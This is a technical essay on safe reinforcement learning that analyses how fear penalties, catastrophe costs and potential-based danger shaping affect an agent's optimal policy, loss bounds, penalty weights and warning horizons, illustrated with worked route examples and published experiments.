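For task return alone, applying the argument behind Theorem 1 directly to the learned estimate gives a simpler and stronger bound. The loss is at most λ times the average estimate on the *original* policy's states. False alarms can raise this bound, while missed dangers make the agent less safe without raising it. If the original policy is never in danger but the fear model gives 1 instead of 0 on 1% of its steps, the agent may lose up to 0.4 per step with λ = 40, and up to 0.005 with the weight of 0.5 used for the Atari games. A designer who wants to protect task return should therefore test the fear model for false alarms along the best known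 policy for the task.

### Bounds for any error in the reward

If a danger penalty, or any other alteration, changes the task reward by at most δ at every step, a policy that is optimal for the altered reward loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in discounted task return. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) gives a short proof of this standard bound. The alteration shifts the value of any policy by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). In the worst case, it lowers the value of the best policy by that amount and raises the value of the chosen policy by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2.

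They also show that the bound is tight. In their example, one action earns 1 and another earns 1 − 2δ, but the altered reward is 1 − δ for both, so the agent can't tell them apart and may choose the worse one forever. In a similar example where each reward was randomly and independently too high or too low by δ, the average loss was still a quarter of the maximum.

For a fear penalty, δ equals λ because F can be as high as 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the general bound is 100, which equals the highest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the original policy spends 1% of its time in danger, Theorem 1 gives a bound of 0.5 on the same scale. This bound is smaller because it counts the penalty only in danger, while the general bound allows for an error at every step.

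More recent work suggests that bounds of this kind are usually very loose. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn inside a model of their environment, and bounds the error in a single policy's return by δ/(1 − γ) plus a term for errors in predicted state transitions. The bound held in all 525 test cases, but it exceeded the true error by a median factor of 29 in one set and 286 in the other. In a few cases the error came within 0.1% of the bound, so a much lower bound would not hold in every case. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) tightens the standard result, but the improvement comes from how it treats transition errors.

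Much of the slack arises because adding two worst cases ignores errors that cancel. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* found that the error in the difference between two policies was often smaller than the sum of their separate errors. The bound λ(ε − ε') is tighter than λε for the same reason. Danger that both policies encounter lowers their scores equally, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

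A large change to the reward can also leave the optimal policies unchanged. For example, a danger potential with λ = 40 changes individual rewards by up to 40, so the general bound on the loss at γ = 0.99 is 8,000, but the actual loss is zero because the same policies remain optimal. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) bounds the loss using a distance between reward functions, computed after converting both to a standard form to discount differences that come only from shaping.

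Other recent bounds deal directly with the movement of the policy away from its data. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the reward used in training has a correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions of a reference policy. With both rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the training reward centered on zero, they prove that the new policy improves on the reference by at least

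r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

where m is its average training reward and χ² measures how far its visits have moved from those of the reference policy. With r = 0.9 and m = 0.5, a χ² of 1 guarantees a gain of 0.07, while a χ² of 2 allows a loss of 0.13. The guarantee excludes policies that go anywhere the reference never goes, since the correlation reveals nothing about those places. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a bound with a similar structure, in which a "coverage factor" multiplies the error on the sampled data. The factor can grow without limit where the trained model often goes and the data rarely do.

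### Lost return is not safety

All of these results limit how much return the agent can lose, but none guarantees fewer catastrophes. A penalty of zero satisfies Theorem 1, and so does λ = 1.9 in the two-route example, where the agent loses no return but still slips in one episode in fifty.

The comparison in the proof implies that the penalized policy never collects more F than the original policy. But catastrophes can increase while danger visits fall. Suppose we add a third route to the example, a four-step path along a ledge with a single danger state, where the chance of slipping is 0.025.

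| Route | Task return | Danger visits per episode | Chance of catastrophe | Return after penalty, λ = 1 and F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5.83 | 1.99 | 0.0199 | 3.84 |
| Ledge | 5.80 | 1 | 0.025 | **4.80** |
| Long | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The penalty moves the agent from the short route to the ledge. This lowers task return by only 0.03, far less than the 0.99 that the sharper bound allows, but catastrophes rise from one episode in 50 to one in 40. Using a calibrated danger estimate with a two-step horizon doesn't prevent the switch. At λ = 40, the short route scores 4.64 after the penalty and the ledge scores 4.80, because the estimate counts some of the short route's slips twice.

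The same inequality can limit danger if a safe alternative exists. Suppose the best danger-free policy's task return is lower than the optimum by G. After penalties, the penalized policy must do at least as well as this danger-free policy, so λε' can't exceed G, and its danger visits are at most G/λ. In the example, G is 3.83, so λ = 40 allows at most 0.096 danger visits per episode. If no danger state has a slip chance above 0.025, the chance of catastrophe is then at most 0.0024 per episode. This holds only if F is 1 in every danger state, because the agent receives no penalty for visiting a danger state that the estimate misses.

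## When a danger term changes behavior for good and when it only affects learning

Fear penalties, catastrophe costs and danger potentials all make dangerous routes look worse at some point in learning, but only some change which policy is optimal. A designer can tell which ones do by adding up the danger term over whole trajectories.

### Adding up the danger term

Take the episodes that a policy can produce from a given start state. Add up the danger term along each one, with the usual discounting, and average the sums by probability. Call the result D, and let J be the policy's task return, so that the agent maximizes J + D. If π* is optimal for the task, another policy π overtakes it when

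D(π) − D(π*) > J(π*) − J(π).

For π to replace a policy that is optimal for the task alone, the danger term has to favor π by more than π loses in task return. If D is the same for every policy, the danger term favors none of them and the optimal policies don't change. If D differs between policies, the optimum changes once the danger term's preference for another policy exceeds the gap in task return, which is 3.83 in the two-route example.

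| Danger term | D, short route | D, long route | Long route is optimal above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear penalty, F = 1 in danger states | −1.99λ | 0 | λ = 1.93 |
| Catastrophe cost | −0.0199P | 0 | P = 192.5 |
| Danger potential, zero at every ending | 0 | 0 | No weight |
| Danger potential, −λ at the catastrophe | −0.0199λ | 0 | λ = 192.5 |

A fear penalty is never positive, so a policy that never enters danger has the highest possible D, which is zero. If that policy is also optimal for the task, it stays optimal at any penalty weight. Suppose the example had another route of four safe steps. It would return 6, slightly more than the short route's 5.83, and would stay optimal under any fear penalty. The penalty could still break a tie by making an equally good policy that passes through danger suboptimal. The guarantee for the safe policy requires the danger estimate to be zero along it,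 because false alarms there would make its D negative.

If every optimal policy enters danger, a fear penalty leaves the optimum alone only below the switching weight.

When the danger potential is zero at every ending, the danger term sums to zero in every episode, so a designer can check it from a log without knowing how often the agent slips. Other terms, such as the bonus of 10 and charge of 990 at d1, cancel only on average, so checking them requires that rate. The test covers only the start state used for the sums, so the designer has to repeat it for any other state where episodes can begin.

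### How a danger potential loses its guarantee

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, state the condition for potentials that may depend on anything, including the agent's history. If Φ_t is the potential at step t and the episode ends at step N, the shaping terms from step t onward add up to

γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t.

Adding a danger term leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the expected return it adds from step t onward does not depend on the action taken at step t. When the term is a difference in potential between successive steps, that return can depend on the action through the potential at the end of the episode or at step t itself.

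The agent's actions influence where an episode ends, so the potential at the last step, Φ_N, can favor some policies over others. Forbes and colleagues report that Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the last step, whichever state that is. It is easy to forget this with a learned danger estimate. A fear model will give a value close to 1 at the catastrophe, so code that computes −λF(s) everywhere sets the potential there to about −λ. This has the same effect as a catastrophe penalty of λ, which is why the agent switches routes at λ = 192.5. With λ = 40, it would still take the short route.

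A designer who wants to penalize catastrophes might do this on purpose, since it applies the penalty and gives early warning. With discounting, though, the penalty is only γ^N λ, so it is smaller for later catastrophes.

Müller and Kudenko point out that the potential must also be zero when the trainer cuts an episode off for running too long. Otherwise, an agent in d2 at the cutoff would have lost 40 in reward without getting it back.

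Suppose the fear model is still learning when the agent enters d1. F(d1) is 0.5, so the agent receives a penalty of 20. The model then updates, and F(d1) rises to 0.8. If the code uses the new estimate when the agent leaves, it adds back 32, and the agent gains a net reward of 12 by passing through danger. If the estimate had fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent would have lost 12.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that shaping with changing potentials still leaves the optimal policies unchanged if each potential carries a time index. The shaping term is then γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t), where each potential is fixed at its value when the agent arrived in that state. The refund for d1 is therefore 20, whatever the model has learned since. Shaping with fixed potentials is equivalent to a choice of initial Q-values, but according to Forbes and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko also proved that this equivalence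 doesn't hold when the potentials change over time.

If a replay buffer stores moves with the shaping terms they had when they were recorded, the agent may learn about entering d1 from an old estimate and about leaving it from a new one, so the two terms don't cancel. Recomputing both potentials with the current model whenever a move is replayed avoids the mismatch.

**Potentials that depend on the action.** Some danger models, such as the safety critic of Honari and colleagues, rate actions instead of states. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to such potentials by adding γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) to the reward. Each action's learned value is then its true value minus Φ(s, a). Because Φ(s, a) differs between actions, the agent has to add it back when choosing an action.

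Without this correction, a danger potential biases the agent toward the dangerous choice. With a catastrophe cost of 250 added to the two-route example, the short route is worth 0.86 and the long route is worth 2.00, so the long route is optimal. If Φ is −40 for choosing the short route and zero for all other choices, the learned values are 40.86 for the short route and 2.00 for the long one, so an agent that picks the higher learned value takes the dangerous route. Adding the potentials back restores 0.86 and 2.00.

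### Turning advice into a potential

Most fear signals are not potentials. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any bonus into one. The agent learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), for a reward of minus the bonus. Once learned, Φ(s, a) equals minus the bonus plus γΦ(s', a') on average. The agent therefore receives the original bonus, on average, as the potential difference γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a). Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that the agent would not need the correction for action-dependent potentials if Φ started at zero.

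Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the flaw. Starting Φ at zero removes the need for a correction only for the first state and action the agent ever visits. After that, Φ has changed, and the agent has to correct for its current value. They demonstrated this on a two-by-two grid with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent settled on the optimal policy only with the correction. Without it, the agent failed to do so even when it began by exploring in half of its moves.

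But when the adviser rewarded moves toward the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The rewards it had learned from contained older values of Φ, while the correction used the latest one. Good advice pushes Φ further below zero as learning goes on, so the correction subtracted too much from the actions the adviser recommended. A fear penalty has the opposite sign, so the same lag should make the agent overvalue dangerous actions for a while.

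### Fading the signal out

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task reward and, separately, the long-run value of following the advice. It multiplies the advice value by a weight, adds the result to the Q-value, and chooses the action with the highest total. The weight starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent acts on the task reward alone.

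In the small grid, PIES found the optimal policy even with the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart-Pole. The researchers tried several values to choose how fast the advice faded. Fast fading suited bad advice and slow fading suited good advice, so a designer who can't test several speeds needs to know roughly how good the advice is beforehand.

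With a fear penalty as the advice, the agent in the two-route example would behave safely at first but not permanently. Suppose λ = 40, F is 1 in danger states, the weight fades over 200 episodes, and the agent's estimates are accurate throughout. The advice lowers the short route's score by 79.6 times the current weight, so the agent takes the long route until the weight falls below 0.048. This happens about ten episodes before the fade ends, and the agent takes the short route from then on. With λ = 2, it would switch after eight episodes.

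Fading out the danger penalty is reasonable if catastrophes matter mainly during training, as when a laboratory wants to protect an expensive robot while it learns, and the designer trusts the task reward. But fading can fail even when the task-optimal policy is safe, because the network may then forget the danger. A separate fear model, like that of Lipton and colleagues, would not help because, although it may still detect the danger after the fade, its output no longer affects what the agent does.

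Behboudian and colleagues did not test for this. Their grids were small enough for a table of values, and their Cart-Pole agent used fixed features instead of a deep network. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues report the closest evidence, from agents that used a deep network to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Players must complete long sequences of moves before scoring, so agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The researchers faded that bonus to zero over the first half of training. The agents did well at first, got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered.

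This bonus rewarded exploration, so the result does not directly concern danger. The agents may have forgotten what they had learned, or may have needed the bonus to keep finding new rooms. Still, a network may need a signal to stay near the optimal policy even when that signal doesn't change which policy is optimal. The method also differed slightly from the original PIES, which faded a bias on the agent's choices instead of a bonus in the reward.

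### Giving the signal now and taking it back later

Another approach, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its full bonus until the last step of each episode and then deducts everything it has received, adjusted for discounting, so the bonus adds up to zero. Forbes and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. It works for any bonus that does not depend on the agent's future actions, and the designer does not have to write down a potential.

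Forbes and colleagues also generalized the method so that the deduction can come after a fixed delay or in portions. They proved that every potential-based term that leaves the optimal policies unchanged is equivalent to some schedule of deductions. The danger potential is one such term, a fear penalty that the agent gets back one step later, multiplied by 1/γ. The table shows both versions for λ = 40 without discounting.

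| Term | Short route, goal reached | Short route, slip on leaving d2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fear penalty | −40, −40, 0, 0 | −40, −40, 0 |
| Refund one step later | −40, 0, +40, 0 | −40, 0, +40 |
| Refund at the end (PBIM) | −40, −40, 0, +80 | −40, −40, +80 |

A later refund keeps the fear signal intact for longer, so the agent takes longer to discover that the penalties don't matter in the end. But if the agent slips, the whole refund arrives with the catastrophe. Forbes and colleagues noticed the reverse problem with exploration bonuses, where the large deduction at the end can teach an agent that the states late in an episode are bad. They reduced it by subtracting the average bonus at every step.

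They tested several delays in *DoorKey*, a small grid in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. An exploration bonus rewarded the agent for visiting cells it had seldom visited in that episode. This bonus can make it worthwhile to stall, for instance by turning left and right on the spot. The table shows the setting in which the bonus distorted the optimum most, with the average bonus subtracted in the last three rows.

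| Treatment of the bonus | Steps to reach the goal | Training steps until stable |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Almost always ran out of time | Never |
| Plain bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Deducted at the end (PBIM) | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Deducted after 10 steps | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| Deducted after 1 step | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

The deductions removed much of the distortion and sped up learning. PBIM's bonus provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but its agent still took about 14 more steps than the best agents. PBIM did not learn the task at all when the average was not subtracted. In a milder setting, where the plain bonus did little harm, PBIM's agent learned somewhat more slowly than an agent with the plain bonus but faster than one with no bonus.

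Long episodes are a more serious limit, because a late deduction that cancels an early reward has to make up for all the discounting in between. Episodes of *Montezuma's Revenge* can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the final deduction can reach the order of 10¹⁹. In the 2025 experiments, PBIM agents quickly learned to stand still and never scored. A one-step delay worked best among the delays tested, but agents using it still did worse than agents given the plain bonus. Likewise, a fear penalty of 40 that comes 1,000 steps before the end would require a refund of about 930,000, which the agent would receive even if the episode ended in a crash.

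### Changing the signal only where it would change the choice

Equal sums preserve the optimal policies, but they aren't necessary. For example, adding the task reward a second time doubles every policy's return and keeps their order, although the added sums differ. Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), from the 2025 paper, allows such unequal sums. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the added signal. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy but the signal would make it look as good or better, the method lowers the signal until the action looks slightly worse. If an action is at least as good for the task but the signal would make it look worse, the method raises the signal until the action ties. Otherwise, it doesn't change the signal.

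The method gives an odd result when applied to a fear penalty. With λ = 40, the short route is worth −73.8 after the penalty, and the long route is worth 2.00. If the agent currently takes the short route, the method subtracts slightly more than 75.8 from the long one so that it ranks below the short one, which heavily penalizes the agent for choosing the safer route. If the agent currently takes the long route, the method adds 75.8 to the short one, which makes the two equal.

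The proof that ADOPS preserves the optimal policies assumes that a learner will not settle on a policy if a small change would be no worse now and strictly better once adopted. A learner that stayed on the long route at that tie would violate this assumption. The method also needs accurate value estimates, and these estimates are least reliable early in training.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues trained 20 agents with each version of ADOPS. All versions ended with higher average scores than PIES, PBIM and the delayed deductions. The best version phased in the correction to give the value estimates time to improve, and it also beat the plain bonus by a statistically significant margin. These agents could keep using the exploration bonus until the end of training. No one has tested whether ADOPS would help an agent remember danger. If the task reward penalizes a catastrophe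 too little, ADOPS will preserve the wrong policy, just as a potential does.

### What the optimum is and what the learner finds

A recent experiment with safety costs shows how much the choice of potential can matter. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained a task policy together with a backup policy, which was trained to avoid ever breaking a safety rule. The backup took over whenever the task policy's chosen action was too risky. In one grid world, the rule extended over several moves, so a 22-state automaton tracked how close the agent was to breaking it. The researchers added two different potentials to the safety cost, both in this method and in ordinary Q-learning with a fixed penalty weight.

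| Potential | Backup policy in *RECREG* | Q-learning with a fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Higher the closer the automaton is to a violation | Slightly unstable, ended with a suboptimal result | Collapsed to the safest policy and earned no reward |
| Number of automaton steps back to its initial state | More stable, reached the optimal result | Became safer and earned more reward |

An agent that is safe because it does nothing useful seems to contradict the invariance theorem. The experiment does not distinguish between the two possible explanations.

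The shaping terms may not have cancelled. *RECREG* does not discount the backup policy's costs before a violation, but the formula for its shaping term includes γ. Summing that term without discounting leaves a remainder of −(1 − γ) times the potential of each state visited. Because the remainder is a negative cost, the agent gets a small credit for every step it spends in a state with a high potential, which here means close to a violation. This can't be the full explanation, because the second potential leaves a similar remainder and still helped. As defined, the second potential is also infinite at a violation, so it breaks the rule about endings and adds a severe catastrophe cost, which may account for some of its success. Neither problem with discounting arises for the Q-learning agent. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute that agent's collapse to the difficulty of balancing reward against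 a fixed penalty.

The other explanation is that the terms did cancel but the agents failed to find the optimum. The theorem does not guarantee that a learner reaches it in a limited number of steps. In another of Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, the only reward was at the goal and the potential pointed straight to it. Agents still failed to find the optimal path within 250,000 steps unless a constant added to the potential matched their initial Q-values.

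Danger potentials can also mislead an agent when danger rises slowly. Since the potential −λF is negative, discounting slightly shrinks the penalty for the new state, and the agent gains whenever danger rises by less than a factor of 1/γ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 40, a step from F = 0.5 to F = 0.504 earns about 0.04. Danger could double from 0.5 to 1 over 70 equal percentage increases, with a small positive shaping reward on every step. Over the full episode, the shaping rewards don't change which policy is optimal, but a learner that has not yet seen the end has been encouraged to approach the catastrophe.

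A short test can also lead to the opposite error, mistaking a delay in learning for a lasting change in behavior. In the two-route example, a danger potential with λ = 40 delays the switch to the short route until the agent has tried that route 57 times. If the agent explores in 5% of its choices, picking a route at random each time, it tries the short route in one episode out of 40, so the switch takes about 2,300 episodes. A designer who stopped after 1,000 episodes would see an agent that almost always takes the long route and might wrongly conclude that the potential had made it permanently safe.

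## How the penalty weight and the fear horizon trade off

A designer who uses a fear penalty has to choose a weight λ and a horizon k, and the best value of each depends on the other. A longer horizon matters mainly because an agent may collect rewards for many steps between a fatal mistake and the catastrophe, and discounting shrinks any penalty that comes only at the end.

### How delay raises the required charge

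Thomas and colleagues calculated how large the penalty for a catastrophe must be in a deterministic environment. The agent stays in the catastrophic state forever and receives a penalty C at every step. They assume that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that catastrophe comes at most H steps after a fatal mistake, such as a move into an irrecoverable state.

At best, an agent that makes such a mistake receives r_max for H steps and then pays C forever, for a total of

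[r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H] / (1 − γ).

An agent that stays safe receives at least r_min at every step, or r_min/(1 − γ) in total. Every safe action is therefore better than every fatal one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The table applies this rule to rewards between 0 and 1. A penalty of C at every step lowers the agent's discounted return as much as a one-time penalty of C/(1 − γ), shown in the last column.

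| Discount factor γ | Delay H | C must exceed | As a one-time charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 151 | 15,120 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

Each extra step of delay multiplies the first term of the rule by 1/γ. The term doubles every 69 steps if γ is 0.99, and about every 7 steps if γ is 0.9.

A reward for staying alive has the same effect as a penalty for failing, since adding a constant b to every ordinary reward lowers the required penalty C by b. Simulated robot tasks often include such a bonus. Thomas and colleagues removed it from three of their four tasks so that the task reward would not already include the safety goal.

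Massiani and colleagues' threshold for a one-time cost contains the same exponential term. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the worst safe state has value 0, their threshold is exactly 1 higher than the last column of the table, because they allow for one more reward in the catastrophic state itself. But their formula uses the value of the best safe policy instead of r_min, which the rule above uses, so their threshold is much lower when the safe options are good. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the best safe policy is worth at least 50, half the maximum, from every safe state. A delay of 100 steps then requires a one-time cost of about 39 instead of 174, and a delay of 10 steps requires none.

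Raising γ weakens the exponential term, but it can also make the safe policy less attractive. For the robot on a shelf, the threshold is 6.89 when a reward keeps 14% of its value per unit of time, 4.42 at 37%, and 4.24 at 51%. Without discounting, it rises to 6, because the drive to the far end then counts in full against the agent's return.

### What an earlier warning saves

A danger estimate can shorten the delay before the charge C applies. If it flags a doomed state h steps before the catastrophe, and C starts there, the delay in the rule falls from H to H − h. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, flagging the state 40 steps early lowers the required charge from 193 to 1.87.

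A fear penalty differs from C in that it stops when the episode ends. It can still be enough if it covers many of the moves between the mistake and the catastrophe. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that some safe path has F = 0 throughout, and that the last m of the H moves carry a penalty of λ, including the move into the catastrophe. The safe path is then certain to be better if

λ > (γ^−H − 1) / (γ^−m − 1).

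The table shows the required weight for a delay of 50 steps.

| Moves that carry the penalty | λ must exceed, γ = 0.99 | λ must exceed, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6 | 1,737 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 278 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 103 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 26.7 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 |

If the penalty covers the whole delay, any λ above 1 is enough to stop the agent from gaining by postponing the catastrophe, whatever the discount factor, because each move after the mistake brings a reward of at most 1 and a penalty of more than 1. If the penalty covers only the last few moves, it has to cancel all the rewards that the agent collected earlier, and discounting shrinks the penalty more than those rewards because it comes later.

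These figures apply only to warnings in states where catastrophe is certain.

### When catastrophe is only likely

In a world with chance, even a cautious action may end in catastrophe, so a larger charge lowers the value of both cautious and reckless actions. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline a rule for this case. They suppose that a cautious action leads to catastrophe with probability at most p, and that a reckless one does so within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. If r_max is positive and r_min is not, their conditions reduce to

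C > [r_max × (1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p) × r_min] / (qγ^H − p).

When q = 1 and p = 0, this is the rule for a world without chance. The argument gives a finite penalty only if qγ^H > p. Otherwise, the cautious action might lead to as much discounted catastrophe as the reckless one, and raising C would not favor the cautious action.

Thomas and colleagues remark that q cannot exceed p, which would make this condition impossible to meet. They divide cautious actions from reckless ones at a single threshold p, so the remark is correct if some reckless action has a risk of exactly p. But there may be a gap between the risks of the two groups. For example, if cautious actions carry a risk of at most 1% and all others carry a risk of at least 50% within ten steps, then with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty above 1.24 is enough.

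The two-route example has such a gap, because the long route has no risk. With γ = 0.99, the formula requires a C of about 509 per step, equivalent to a one-time penalty of about 50,900. The exact calculation without discounting gave only 192.5. The formula is loose because it assumes an agent that survives the short route receives the highest possible reward forever.

If the long route had a 1% risk of its own, the argument would work only if catastrophe on the short route came within 68 steps. With a longer delay, discounting could make the short route's 2% risk count for less than an immediate 1% risk.

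### A longer horizon adds weight

When catastrophe is uncertain, a longer horizon also increases the total penalty. Suppose F is calibrated for the agent's policy, so F(s) is the true probability that following this policy from state s leads to catastrophe within k steps. Summing F over the states the agent enters and averaging over episodes gives the expected number of those states that are followed by a catastrophe within k steps. Each catastrophe has at most k such states before it. Without discounting, the total fear penalty is therefore equivalent, in expectation, to a penalty of at most kλ per catastrophe.

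In the two-route example with k = 2, the expected penalty was 0.0298λ, while a catastrophe cost of P gave an expected cost of 0.0199P. The penalty was therefore equivalent to a catastrophe cost of about 1.5λ. This is less than 2λ because an agent that slips from d1 has entered only that one state.

The full factor of k appears if enough states precede the danger. If both routes begin with ten more safe steps after the agent chooses, the difference in task return is still 3.83, but the estimate also reflects the coming danger during those steps.

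| Horizon k | Original routes: long route is optimal if λ is above | With ten more safe steps: long route is optimal if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192.5 | 192.5 |
| 2 | 128.6 | 96.3 |
| 5 | 128.6 | 38.5 |
| 10 | 128.6 | 19.3 |

In the last column, k times λ is always about 192.5, so a designer who doubles the horizon has to halve the weight to keep the same balance between reward and safety. On the original routes, raising the horizon above 2 has no further effect, because the agent enters no states before d1.

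Discounting makes the total larger than kλ, because the penalties come before the catastrophe and so are discounted less. With k = 20, each catastrophe can count as much as a single penalty of 22λ when it occurs if γ is 0.99, and 72λ if γ is 0.9.

The limit of kλ also depends on F being calibrated for the current policy. Suppose the agent learned F when it slipped 5% of the time and now slips 1%. With k = 2, the expected penalty on the short route would be 0.147λ, or 7.4λ per catastrophe, and the agent would switch routes at λ = 26. With a hard estimate, the penalty is even larger, at 100λ per catastrophe.

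### Warnings that come too late or cover too much

A fear horizon can be too short. Before Lipton and colleagues raised the horizon k to 20 in Cart-Pole, some of their agents survived for millions of moves while others kept failing. The researchers compared the fear models' outputs and found that, in the bad runs, the models gave a nonzero probability of danger for exactly the five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, the outputs often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspect that this gradual increase gave the agent more to learn from.

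The longer horizon may also have helped by increasing the total penalty, which could have grown up to fourfold between 5 and 20 steps if λ stayed the same. The fear models' outputs support the explanation about timing, but an experiment that kept k times λ constant would have separated the effect of timing from that of a larger penalty.

The car approaching a pedestrian shows how to estimate the shortest useful horizon. It travels at 20 meters per second and needs 25 meters to stop. If the agent makes ten decisions per second and k is 5, the danger zone for a car that does not brake begins half a second before impact, 10 meters from the pedestrian. Braking has to start at least 25 meters away, so the horizon has to cover at least 13 steps to include any state in which braking can still prevent the collision.

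In theory, a large enough penalty in doomed states can still change the optimal policy. But the agent must then learn to avoid the unpenalized states that lead to them, and a neural network may forget this. Lipton and colleagues observed more generally that the fear penalty did not seem to help when it began only after catastrophe was inevitable.

A horizon can also be too long. In the two-route example with a hard estimate, suppose the danger zone grows to include the first state of the long route, perhaps because the agent could still cross over to d1 from there. The short route then has an expected penalty of 1.99λ and the long route has a penalty of λ. The penalties differ by only 0.99λ, so the switching weight rises from 1.93 to 3.87. If the zone covered two states of the long route, that route would have the larger penalty, and no weight would make the agent choose it.

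Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) found problems at both extremes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They trained a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged walking robot would avoid failure for a given number of steps. A safety filter then changed the robot's actions where necessary to keep the predicted safety from falling too fast. They trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it with stronger pushes and on uneven ground.

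| Prediction horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 step | Shortsighted, with more failures under strong disturbances |
| 25 steps (half a second) | Best or nearly best success rate in most conditions |
| 50 steps | Harder to train and often too cautious, with lower returns and sometimes more failures |

The paper also tests a horizon of 10 steps. It chooses 25, but its list of settings gives 5, so it is unclear which value the main experiments used.

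The filter does not subtract anything from the reward, so these results cannot confirm the kλ calculation. They do suggest that distant failures are hard to predict. Ju and colleagues gave training examples with more distant failures less influence by multiplying their weight by 0.95 for each step until the failure. A failure 25 steps away therefore had 28% of the full weight, and one 50 steps away would have 8%.

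Under pushes on flat ground, the new predictor warned of a failure 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls. It missed fewer failures but raised more false alarms (7.4% against 1.6%). When each predictor controlled the safety filter, the earlier warnings led to better results under pushes, but the two did about equally well under random noise in the robot's actions. False alarms may do more harm in a fear penalty than in a safety filter, because they make safe routes look worse throughout training.

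### What a large weight costs during learning

The thresholds above are minimums, so a designer who does not know H might choose a very large penalty. Thomas and colleagues tested how such a penalty affects learning. Their algorithm, SMBPO, learns several models of how a robot moves and uses them to simulate short runs from states the robot has visited, so the agent can learn from simulated failures as well as real ones. The algorithm sets C by the rule, using the lowest and highest rewards it has observed.

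On simulated robots that had to move forward without falling or, in one task, without hitting their heads on the ground, SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than four methods that learn without a model of the environment, with a fraction of their violations. A version with the penalty C set to 0 learned about as quickly but had more violations. When C was set by hand, a larger value led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward.

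In this algorithm, H enters the formula for C and also sets the length of the simulated continuations. Longer continuations reveal danger earlier, but they also accumulate more errors from the learned models. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps and found 10 slightly better. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, going from 5 to 10 steps raises the required C only from 0.05 to 0.11, so the improvement probably came from the longer simulations.

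They also proved a safety guarantee for imperfect models. The agent considers a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and it plans for the worst of them. If any action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest such value is safe. The guarantee doesn't cover the tested algorithm, which used the average prediction because planning for the worst was too cautious and hampered exploration.

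*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) analyzes another difficulty with large penalties for rare accidents. Suppose an ordinary drive returns between −1 and 1, and an accident returns −r. Accidents with probability p lower the expected return by about pr. If pr is much smaller than 1, the agent may accept the accidents to overtake more often. Keeping the accident probability below p therefore requires r to be much larger than 1/p.

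The variance of the return is then about pr². If p is one in a billion and r is a billion, the variance is a billion, and the standard deviation is about 32,000 times the largest ordinary return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the gradient, the estimate of how to improve the policy, becomes at least as hard to measure. Subtracting a typical return from each sample is a common way to reduce noise, but they point out that the typical return would be just as hard to estimate.

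In the two-route example, the main harm is to learning the rest of the task. Estimating the short route's return with a standard error of 1 takes a number of episodes equal to the variance of that return.

| Penalty | Episodes needed for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| Catastrophe cost of 200 | 848 |
| Catastrophe cost of 2,000 | 78,700 |
| Calibrated fear penalty, k = 2, λ = 128.6 | 1.2 |

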